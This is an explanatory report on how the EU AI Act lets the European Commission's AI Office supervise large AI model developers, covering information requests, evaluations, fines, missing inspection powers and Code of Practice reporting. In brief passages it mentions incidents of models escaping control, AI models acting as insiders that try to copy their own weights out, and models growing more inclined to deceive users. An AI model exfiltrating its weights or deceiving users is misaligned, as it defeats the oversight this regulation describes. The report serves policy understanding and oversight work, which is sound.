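# European Union oversight of AI companies and how far it reaches into their internal operations

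## Who supervises AI model developers in the European Union, and under which rules

The European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of large AI models through its AI Office. It does so under the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The developers include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States and Mistral in France. They have had duties under the Act since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties with investigations and fines since 2 August 2026.

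A supervisor can examine an AI company's model, its documents about the model, or its conduct, and each requires different powers. It can run some of its own tests on a released model with an ordinary customer's account. Reading internal documents, such as test results and accounts of the training, requires a right to demand them. Conduct includes how engineers use a model before its release, what they do when a test goes badly, and how well they guard the files. Checking that the documents match what staff actually do requires more intrusive powers, such as interviews or inspection of the company's own systems.

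The AI Act takes much of its vocabulary from EU product law. Companies "place" a model "on the market", and in serious cases the Commission can ask them to withdraw or recall it, as an authority would with an unsafe consumer product. It is an open question how much the Commission can learn under a law of this type about what goes on inside an AI laboratory.

### Models and systems

The Act has separate rules for AI models and AI systems. Its definition of an AI system, reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*, is a machine-based system with some autonomy that works out from its inputs how to produce outputs such as text or decisions. The Act does not define the plain term "AI model", but Recital 97, in the explanatory preamble, partly fills the gap. According to the text hosted by artificialintelligenceact.eu, a model is a component that becomes a system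 only when further parts, such as a user interface, are added. OpenAI's GPT models are models in this sense. ChatGPT, the chat service that runs on them, is a system, and so is a bank's customer-service assistant that runs on a GPT model under the bank's own logo.

A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently do many different tasks and that developers can build into many different products. Because that definition is broad, the European Commission set a numerical threshold in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. As the Commission's *General FAQ* explains, a model ordinarily qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. That is roughly the computation needed to train a model with one billion parameters,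 which is small by current standards. A model above the threshold may still be too narrow to qualify, and one below it may be general enough to count.

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes responsible for it only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Even then, the company has to document only its own changes. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission has announced that it will base its enforcement on them.

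### When a model counts as having systemic risk

The heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The examples in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) include chemical and biological incidents, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the AI.

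The European Commission's *Article 51*, a page of its online edition of the Act, gives two ways for a model to enter this class. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The law presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

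The capability standard and the compute figure can come to cover different models. The standard is relative to the most advanced models, so it rises as they improve, while the figure stays the same until the Commission changes it. The figure also measures arithmetic operations, which are only a proxy for ability, so a developer with better training methods could reach the same capabilities with fewer operations. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary and names algorithmic improvements as one possible reason. In the meantime, the Commission can designate a model that meets the standard but falls below the figure, though it must know enough about the model to do so, and the developer may have had no obligation to report it.

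For models over the line, the developer has to come forward. The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the procedure:

- The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.
- With the notification, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics.
- If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model stays in the class, and the provider's extra duties count from the moment the model crossed the threshold. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end once it has informed the provider.
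- A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

Developers must notify the Commission even if they have only learned that a model will meet the condition. They usually plan the size of a training run in advance, so they may know that a model will pass 10^25 operations well before they finish training it, let alone release it. Notification is therefore one of the few points at which the Act can give the Commission information about a model still in development. That information is limited, since the notification need only show that the model meets the condition. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

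### What providers have to do

The duties fall on the "provider", which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This applies wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the model. A provider places a model on the market when it first supplies it in the EU for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission counts access through an application programming interface (which lets other software call the model), downloads, cloud services and integration into an app. It also counts some uses within a company, where the internal process is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. How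 these rules apply to a powerful model that its developer does not release is disputed.

Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page gives in full:

- Keep technical documentation of the model, including how the company trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it to the authorities on request.
- Give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do.
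- Have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to respect rights holders who have opted out of having their works mined for data.
- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

Providers must also cooperate with the Commission, and those from outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU. Developers who release a model openly, letting anyone freely download and modify its weights (the numbers learned in training), are exempt from the first two duties in the list. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

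Providers of those models have further duties under Article 55, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces:

- Evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave.
- Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including those that stem from the model's development.
- Record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
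- Protect the model and the physical infrastructure around it with adequate cybersecurity.

Article 53 mostly requires documents, and the most revealing one, the technical documentation, reaches the Commission only when it asks. Article 55 deals much more with conduct. It requires companies to test their models and protect the weights, but a supervisor cannot tell from the released product how hard the testers tried or who can copy the weights. The article does not provide for officials to be present while companies do this work. Apart from incident reports, what the Commission learns depends on what companies write down and how it uses its investigative powers.

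The Act also uses loose terms, such as "adequate" cybersecurity and "state of the art". Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice, which is far more detailed, or by persuading the Commission that another method is good enough. The term "serious incident" fits Article 55 awkwardly. The Act defines it as an incident or malfunction of an AI *system* that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. But Article 55 applies to providers of *models*, and a model's most serious failures may happen in testing, before anyone has built a product with it.

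### Who supervises whom

The Commission has exclusive authority over general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules on systems. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, calls this a hybrid model. It contrasts this with EU data protection law, which national authorities in principle enforce and where they must cooperate on cross-border cases.

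Under the Act's definitions, every reference to the AI Office means the Commission, so the Office is not an independent agency. A decision against OpenAI or Google therefore comes from the same institution that promotes Europe's technological sovereignty. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen an already tense relationship between the Commission and the big American developers.

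In July 2026 the EU's legislators changed how the European Commission and national authorities divide the supervision of AI systems, through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the Commission's AI Office now has sole charge of a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying model. It also has sole charge of systems that form part of the very large online platforms and search engines designated under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. The Commission therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises the bank's assistant, which uses another company's model. National authorities still supervise some systems built on a company's own model, including those in regulated products,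 critical infrastructure and the courts.

A national authority investigating a high-risk system may need information about the underlying model, which it does not supervise. If it cannot get the information itself, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office, which has 30 days to supply whatever it considers relevant. This arrangement relies heavily on one office, and member states have been slow to organise. They had to name their authorities and contact points by 2 August 2025, but in March 2026, according to Marcelin, the Commission's list had contact points for eight of the 27. The European Data Protection Supervisor, a separate EU authority, covers AI systems that the EU's own institutions use.

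Several bodies advise but do not make decisions. The European AI Board has one representative from each member state and helps national authorities coordinate. An Advisory Forum brings in industry, civil society and academia. The Scientific Panel matters most for model developers, because it can send the Commission a "qualified alert" that a model poses systemic risk, and the Commission can then designate the model as such. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts only two months before enforcement began (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They serve renewable two-year terms, and no more than three can be nationals of the same country. According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about incidents in which models had escaped control, whether humans can still monitor models, and AI that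 improves itself.

The AI Office needs its own staff as well as expert advice, and the preamble to the amending regulation urges the Commission to give it enough permanent employees with deep technical expertise. That passage leaves the budget procedure unchanged, so it does not guarantee the staff will be hired. The AI Office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with model providers. The channel may be very useful relative to its cost, since insiders can describe conduct that was never documented.

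### The timetable

The Act's rules took effect in stages, so what the Commission could demand depended on the date. The dates for models come from the Act's final article, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, and from the Commission's FAQ.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models begin |
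| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties, including through fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 |

For a year, model providers had legal duties that the Commission could not enforce. The Commission worked with companies informally during that time, and promised to treat signatories of the Code of Practice as acting in good faith even if they did not immediately carry out every commitment. The July 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the date when enforcement against model providers would start.

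Older models have longer to comply. A model that went on sale in the EU in June 2025 has until August 2027, while one that the same company launched that September is already subject to enforcement. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) advises providers to determine which group each of their models belongs to and to record their reasoning.

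## The powers the AI Act gives the Commission over model providers

The Commission's powers over model providers are set out in Articles 88 to 94 of the AI Act, and Article 101 covers fines. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive authority to enforce the duties on model providers. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories of the Code of Practice follow it. It also gives "downstream providers", companies that build systems on somebody else's model, a right to complain. The Commission's main powers are to request information (Article 91), evaluate a model (Article 92) and request measures (Article 93).

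*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes these tools as designed to escalate in sequence. Most cases will probably follow that sequence, but the Act requires it at only two points, and the Commission can skip steps elsewhere. The Commission must find a provider's information insufficient before it evaluates a model to check compliance, and it must evaluate a model before it requests measures to reduce a systemic risk.

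### Dialogue before formal steps

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before each formal step. The dialogue most relevant to a company's internal operations is the one before an evaluation. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, it can cover the provider's internal testing of the model, its internal safeguards against systemic risk and its other internal procedures. Article 101 contains no fine for declining to talk, so the Office has to make a formal request if a provider declines.

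The Office also holds "technical compliance dialogues", an informal practice that it began in 2025. The European Commission calls them a "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, an answer on its help pages, and expects them to intensify. The Office may turn to its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient. In a dialogue, engineers can clear up a misunderstanding in an afternoon that would take weeks by letter, but the Office sees only what the company chooses to show it. Christoph warns that if the first dialogues produce only vague assurances, providers will draw conclusions about how willing the Office is to confront them.

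### Requests for information

Under Article 91, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, and for any additional information necessary to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. As worded, the necessity test applies only to the additional information. The Commission need not show that it needs the documentation, because the provider should already have it ready.

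Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum content of the technical documentation. For general-purpose models it includes:

- the tasks the model is meant for, its architecture, number of parameters, release date, licence and acceptable-use policy
- the design of the training process, with the main choices and the reasons for them
- the data for training and testing, where it came from and how the company selected and cleaned it
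- the computation and time that training took, and the energy it consumed, known or estimated

Providers of models with systemic risk must add their evaluation strategies and results. Where applicable, they must also describe their adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model such as fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

This documentation describes the model far more than the people who run it. Annex XI does not cover the minutes of a meeting where managers decided to release a model despite a worrying test, or logs showing which employees opened the model's weights file. The Commission would have to request these as additional information and explain why it needs them. The need for access logs should be fairly easy to explain, since Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity and a written security policy cannot show whether anyone follows it.

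A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Article 91 does not say how long the deadline should be. The procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let a provider ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline passes. The Commission then considers whether an extension would harm the investigation.

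The provider answers through its EU representative or the people authorised to act for it. Its lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains fully responsible for what is in it. Wilson Sonsini therefore advises companies to decide in advance who will handle requests and who will check the answers for accuracy.

### Evaluations

Under Article 92, the Commission may conduct an evaluation, which is its own examination of a model, on two grounds. The AI Office must consult the European AI Board in either case.

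One ground for testing a model is to assess whether its provider complies with its obligations. The Commission can use this ground only after it has gathered information under Article 91 and found it insufficient. If it doubts that a company has documented its training process accurately, for example, it must first request and read the documents, and it can test the model only if they leave the question open.

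The other ground, investigating systemic risks at EU level, has no such condition. If the Commission has reason to think that a model helps people build biological weapons, it can demand access at once. This ground covers only models with systemic risk, so the Commission would have to designate any other model as one first or rely on the compliance ground. Christoph writes that an evaluation can follow insufficient information or an alert from the Scientific Panel. The Act is a little broader, since it says the Commission may investigate systemic risks "in particular" after an alert, so it can also investigate without one.

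The Commission can request access to a model through an application programming interface or other appropriate technical means, including source code. The 2026 implementing regulation extends this to model weights and employee-level access. The Commission may use its own staff or appoint independent experts, including members of the Scientific Panel. Like an information request, an access request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and possible fines, but it must also give reasons.

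### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

The Scientific Panel's 60 experts can prompt the Commission to act by sending the AI Office a qualified alert. According to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, they may do so when they have reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. The alert must give the relevant facts, the panel's reasons and a contact point at the provider. After informing the Board, the Commission may then use any of its powers over models to assess the matter.

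The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a simple majority of the panel's members, 31 of the 60, to issue an alert. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or request measures. It does not have to do any of these, and if it decides not to, it closes the alert. The Office can ask for more material, and the two weeks do not start until the alert is complete.

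The panel can also request company documents for its own work. A third of the members, 20 out of 60, must authorise the request, and the AI Office decides whether it is necessary and proportionate before the Commission sends it to the provider. Only the member leading the task and the appointed contributors may see the documents. If the panel later votes on an alert, most voters will not have read the confidential evidence. That seems a weakness in a procedure that needs 31 votes, though members may also rely on public research and on information they gather themselves.

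### Measures and commitments

Article 93 lets the Commission request measures from a provider "where necessary and appropriate". The word "request" is misleading, because Article 101 makes it punishable to ignore one. According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can request that a provider:

- take appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
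- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about it
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it

The first item does not cover Article 55, which contains the heaviest duties, including model testing, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Suppose the Commission learns from a provider's own documents that hundreds of contractors can copy the weights of its best model. The Commission cannot use the first item to request better security. It would have to evaluate the model and find a serious concern, restrict the model's sale, or fine the company for the infringement and count on the fine to change its behaviour. This gap has no obvious policy reason, and in practice the Commission may get the fix it wants through dialogue, using the other options as a threat.

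The Act sets no separate conditions for restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. Its wording would allow the Commission to request these measures without an evaluation, though any such decision would have to be proportionate. Their effect depends on how the company distributes the model. If customers reach it only through the company's servers, the company can switch off access in the EU. If the company has published the weights, it can take down its own copy, but there may be thousands of other copies that nobody can recall.

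A provider of a model with systemic risk can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, such as adding a safeguard or delaying a feature. The Commission may make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies settle investigations this way without a formal finding that they broke the rules. The Commission can change what a company does quickly this way, but it may never establish what went wrong.

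Article 94 protects providers by applying Article 18 of Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product supervision, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows. Authorities must give exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. They must hear the company first, with at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent.

### Fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, no fine on a model provider may exceed 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

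| Annual worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €300 million | €9 million | €15 million |

The fixed amount sets the maximum fine for companies with turnover below €500 million. For a company with €300 million in turnover, the maximum is 5% of turnover, and for a start-up with almost no revenue it could exceed a year's income. When setting a fine within these limits, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, proportionality, and any commitments the company has made, including those in a code of practice.

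The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's relevant rules, fails to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, refuses access for an evaluation, or fails to answer an information request properly, including by supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

The Commission can therefore fine a company for refusing its requests or misleading it, without proving any other infringement. A company that withholds documents or blocks an evaluation can face the maximum fine even if its model is safe.

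Article 101 has no lower ceiling for these offences. The one Christoph gives, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, belongs to Article 99, which covers AI systems, and applies there to misleading information, as Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* shows. If concealment carried a lower ceiling, a company with a serious breach to hide might do better to refuse access and pay the smaller fine. A single ceiling makes that much less attractive.

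It is less clear whether a company can be fined for misleading the AI Office in an informal dialogue. The Act lists supplying misleading information in the same clause as failing to answer an Article 91 request, and Article 91 requires the Commission to warn about the fines in the request. A company could argue that it received no request and no warning. If the Office hears something important in a dialogue, it would be wise to ask for it again in writing under Article 91.

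### How fine proceedings run

Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 governs the procedure. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply.

The Commission begins the process of fining a provider by opening proceedings, but it can request documents, evaluate a model and request measures before then. A company may therefore have answered questions for months before it learns that the Commission is considering a fine.

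In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the infringement looks established on first examination. The measures can include keeping a model off the market, which makes this one of the few powers that could take effect before a release.

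The legal basis for these interim measures is open to challenge, and only the EU courts could settle the question. The power to impose them appears only in the implementing regulation, not in Articles 88 to 94 or Article 101. The Act authorised the Commission to use that regulation for "detailed arrangements" and procedural safeguards, and a provider could argue that a power to block a product goes well beyond that. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model's availability and that the regulation only lets it do so in time.

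Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings. The provider then has at least 21 days to respond in writing. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about how a company tested a frontier model, but the Commission can extend the deadline if the provider gives good reasons. The response may run to 50 pages, excluding annexes that serve only as evidence, and the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the findings, with protections for confidential material.

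If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a formal decision. If a downstream provider's complaint led to the case, that downstream provider can comment first. The Commission can reopen the case, for instance if the model provider breaks its binding commitments, if the information behind the decision was wrong, or if the model's systemic risks change significantly. If the Commission does impose a fine, the Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase it.

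The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the period begins when the conduct stops. Each investigative step, including an information request, a request for access or an invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts the period. The total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time the case spends in court. For example, if a company gives a misleading answer on 1 October 2026, the Commission has until October 2031. If it sends a further request about the matter in September 2030, it has until September 2035. Later requests could not extend the deadline past October 2036.

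### What the model chapter lacks

The seven articles do not give the Commission the power to inspect premises, question employees, or seize, copy or seal a company's records. None of the article headings listed in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* concerns these powers, and the provisions on information requests and evaluations do not include them either.

The Commission's closest equivalent to an inspection is a model evaluation, for which the implementing regulation allows access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. That access is for examining the model and does not let officials search the company's files or ask an engineer why the team stopped a test early. The Commission can put such a question to the company in writing, and the company's authorised representatives will write the answer, probably with help from its lawyers.

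Article 89 lets the AI Office take "necessary actions" to monitor compliance, but this is unlikely to include entering business premises, because entry interferes with rights that EU law protects and courts expect a clear legal basis for it. The Act's preamble also ties investigations of model providers to the powers provided for in the Act. Companies can invite officials in, and employees can contact the whistleblower channel, but both depend on voluntary cooperation.

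A company must answer an information request, but the model chapter gives the Commission no express power to order it beforehand to preserve evidence such as training logs or internal messages. Article 101 also grants only a power to fine. It mentions periodic penalty payments, which grow each day until a company complies, but only in a sentence about setting the amount.

### Wider powers over AI systems

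The AI Office has most of these missing powers when it supervises AI systems. Under the original Article 75, it could supervise a system whose developer also built the underlying model, with all the powers of a market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale. Those powers came from the Act's rules on systems and from Regulation 2019/1020, which lets authorities inspect sites without notice and enter business premises to obtain evidence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) prints the original Article 75 beside the new text.

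The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) widened the range of systems that the AI Office alone supervises and set out its powers over them in four new articles, 75a to 75d. During an inspection, officials may enter a company's premises in the EU, examine its books and data, and take copies. They may ask staff for explanations on the spot and record the answers, and they may seal premises and records for as long as the inspection requires. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's authorisation, the Office must apply for it. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*, these powers have applied since 2 August 2026, as have the powers over models.

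| Power | Over models | Over AI systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | Yes | Yes |
| Enter business premises in the EU | No | Yes |
| Question staff during an inspection | No | Yes |
| Copy records and seal premises | No | Yes |
| Order a company to keep data | No | Yes |
| Impose daily penalties | No express power | Yes |
| Obtain source code | Yes, for an evaluation | For high-risk systems, if other checks fall short |
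| Maximum fine for misleading information | 3% or €15 million | 1% or €7.5 million |

The daily penalties can reach 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover. At that rate, a company with €20 billion in annual turnover would owe about €2.7 million a day. The amount owed grows with each day of delay, unlike a single fine imposed several years later.

The powers over systems are narrower when it comes to source code. To see a high-risk system's code, the Office must show that it needs it to assess conformity and that tests and checks based on the company's data and documents are exhausted or insufficient. When it investigates a model's systemic risks, it can request source code without trying anything else first. The Office thus has deeper technical access to models, but its powers over systems give it much better means of finding out what people in the company knew and did.

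This division is awkward because the same company often makes both the model and the system. Article 75a limits the use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act, which include the rules on models. So if the Office properly inspected OpenAI's European offices over ChatGPT, it could probably use a document it found there as evidence in a case about the underlying GPT model. But officials must tell the company the subject and purpose of the inspection, and the inspection has to serve the supervision of the system. If they used ChatGPT as a pretext to search for files on an unreleased model, they would risk a challenge in court.

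For now, an inspection could also enforce only a few duties on AI systems, because the July amendments postponed most of the rules for high-risk systems. An inspection in 2026 would mostly be limited to the Act's banned practices or its transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to an AI.

The right of entry also applies only within the EU, so officials could enter Mistral's offices in Paris but not the laboratories of OpenAI or Anthropic in San Francisco. The Office may conduct remote inspections too, but if a company in California refuses to cooperate, the Office cannot call on police and can only impose fines and daily penalties.

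## What companies report about themselves under the Code of Practice

The AI Act requires model providers to keep documentation, much of which the Commission receives only if it asks. The Code of Practice partly changes this, because companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office, without a formal request, regular accounts of how they test, protect and manage their most capable models.

The Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, after independent experts had spent nine months drafting it with comments from companies and civil society. Two of its three chapters, Transparency and Copyright, apply to all providers of general-purpose models and produce little routine reporting. Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter*, for example, the AI Office has to ask for a model's documentation. The regular reports come from the third chapter,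 Safety and Security, which applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

### Legal standing and signatories

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the voluntary Code is an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories who follow it should have less administrative work and more legal certainty than companies that show compliance another way.

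*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. The Commission could therefore find that a company carried out every measure in the Code and still infringed Article 55. Breaking a commitment under the Code is probably not an infringement in itself, because the Commission's power to fine covers breaches of the Act, and the Code is not part of the Act.

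Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews that some 26 companies were among the first to sign the Code. In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI, which develops the Grok models, had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta, which said in 2025 that it would not sign, was not on the list, and neither were the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek. Companies that have not signed have the same duties under the Act, but they have not agreed to send regular reports, so the AI Office would have to request the equivalent information.

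Many signatories probably have nothing to report under the Safety and Security chapter. The experts who led the drafting wrote on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they had assumed the chapter's rules would apply to about 5 to 15 providers.

Signing the Code is also weak evidence of good practice. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) graded the safety frameworks of nine developers. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, followed by OpenAI with a C+ and Google DeepMind with a C. Meta, which had not signed the Code, got a C-, while the signatories xAI and Mistral got a D and an F.

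### The safety framework

A signatory's first document is its Safety and Security Framework, a general plan for managing systemic risk across all its models. It must include:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick tests, for instance after a certain amount of training
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including tiers of increasingly dangerous capability
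- the safeguards that each tier would require
- an estimate of when the company will have a model beyond the highest tier that its models have reached so far
- whether governments or other outsiders influence decisions to go ahead with a model, and how
- who in the company is responsible for managing the risks

A company must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It sets its own tiers for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The company must also justify the tiers and leave a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model's capabilities.

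The company must approve the framework at least two weeks before it releases the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The Office should therefore have the framework about a week before the release, though the Code gives the Office no right to approve or reject it.

At least once a year after a release, the company must review whether the framework is still adequate and whether staff have followed it, noting any lapses and the reasons for them. The Code requires companies to send the Office the framework and any updates, but not the review. A record of a skipped test could therefore stay in the company's files until the Office requests it.

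OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a public example, which OpenAI (2026) released on 28 May. It is a 20-page summary of the company's full framework under the Code, and it also serves as OpenAI's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. For cyberattacks, it has three tiers:

| Tier | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offer help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known methods of attack |
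| 2 | Give small organisations substantial help, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets |
| 3 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal |

OpenAI first runs automated tests with pass marks set in advance, then considers other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to misuse the model. It decides whether a model has reached a tier by "holistic judgment". OpenAI says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but two companies could apply the same tiers to the same results and reach different conclusions.

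The summary has no tiers for harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to that risk exploratory and thinks monitoring use after release may work better than testing the model beforehand. The lack of tiers seems to conflict with the Code, which allows companies to use other criteria only for risks outside the compulsory four. The full version may contain them, and the AI Office can check.

### The Model Report

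The Model Report applies the framework to a particular model, or to several that the company cannot sensibly assess apart. It is the most informative document that the Office receives without asking. It contains:

- a description of the model, how the company trained it and how people use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models
- the principles that the model is meant to follow, along with its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a user writes anything
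- a detailed justification for treating the risks as acceptable, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, and an account of how the company decided to proceed
- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with the methods and scoring
- the safeguards, their limitations and the security measures
- the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months, and how later models may differ

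The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the Office can ask for more. If a model scores badly on a test of biological knowledge, the samples may show whether it lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or failed because the testing software crashed, which the scores alone would not show.

Officials can also compare parts of the report with other evidence. GovAI's policy brief *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* recommends checking the list of principles against the company's own advertising, safety framework and evaluations, any of which might reveal an intended behaviour that the list leaves out.

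The company must give the Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. If the Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, the company must provide an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any developments that materially change the risks, such as a more efficient training method or a model whose reasoning has become harder for people to read. Customers could be using a model for three weeks before the Office sees the test results. Even a full report submitted at the original deadline leaves the Office no time to study it before the release.

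Companies must update the report if something seriously undermines their justification, such as a serious incident or a major new capability. If they deliberately change a model, they must finish the new assessment and update the report before releasing the change. For their most capable models, they must also send an update at least every six months, with a few exceptions, including when the model's capabilities, behavioural tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed.

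OpenAI describes this exception more broadly, saying it applies when the model's capabilities have not materially changed. If a model became more inclined to deceive its users without becoming more capable, the Code would require a six-monthly update, but OpenAI's policy as written would require one only if the change undermined the original justification.

### Protecting the weights from outsiders and staff

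Each company sets a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers it intends to withstand, and describes the goal in the Model Report. The goal must cover outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as the equivalent of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation, starting with major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the company. The goal must also cover insiders and any other attackers the company expects. The Code does not name foreign intelligence services, so whether the goal covers them depends on the company's own assessment.

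The definition of an insider threat is broad. It includes senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have got themselves hired, and AI models that try to copy their own weights out of the company. The required measures include:

- background checks on anyone who might gain access to unreleased weights
- a register of every device that stores the weights, with alerts if someone copies them to an unmanaged device
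- limits on how many people have direct access, with a review of access rights at least every six months
- sandboxes, which isolate a running model from other systems
- periodic integrity tests of staff

A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective if it explains why in the Model Report. The security commitment does not apply to models that are less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing them.

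The Office learns from the report which controls the company says it has. The Code does not specifically require the report to include access logs or the number of people who can reach the weights. OpenAI's public summary mentions encryption, approval by several people, detailed logging and staff screening, but does not identify the outside attackers these measures are meant to stop.

### When outsiders test the model

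Before releasing a model, signatories must test it themselves and have independent evaluators test it too. An evaluator must not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management. The Code makes two exceptions.

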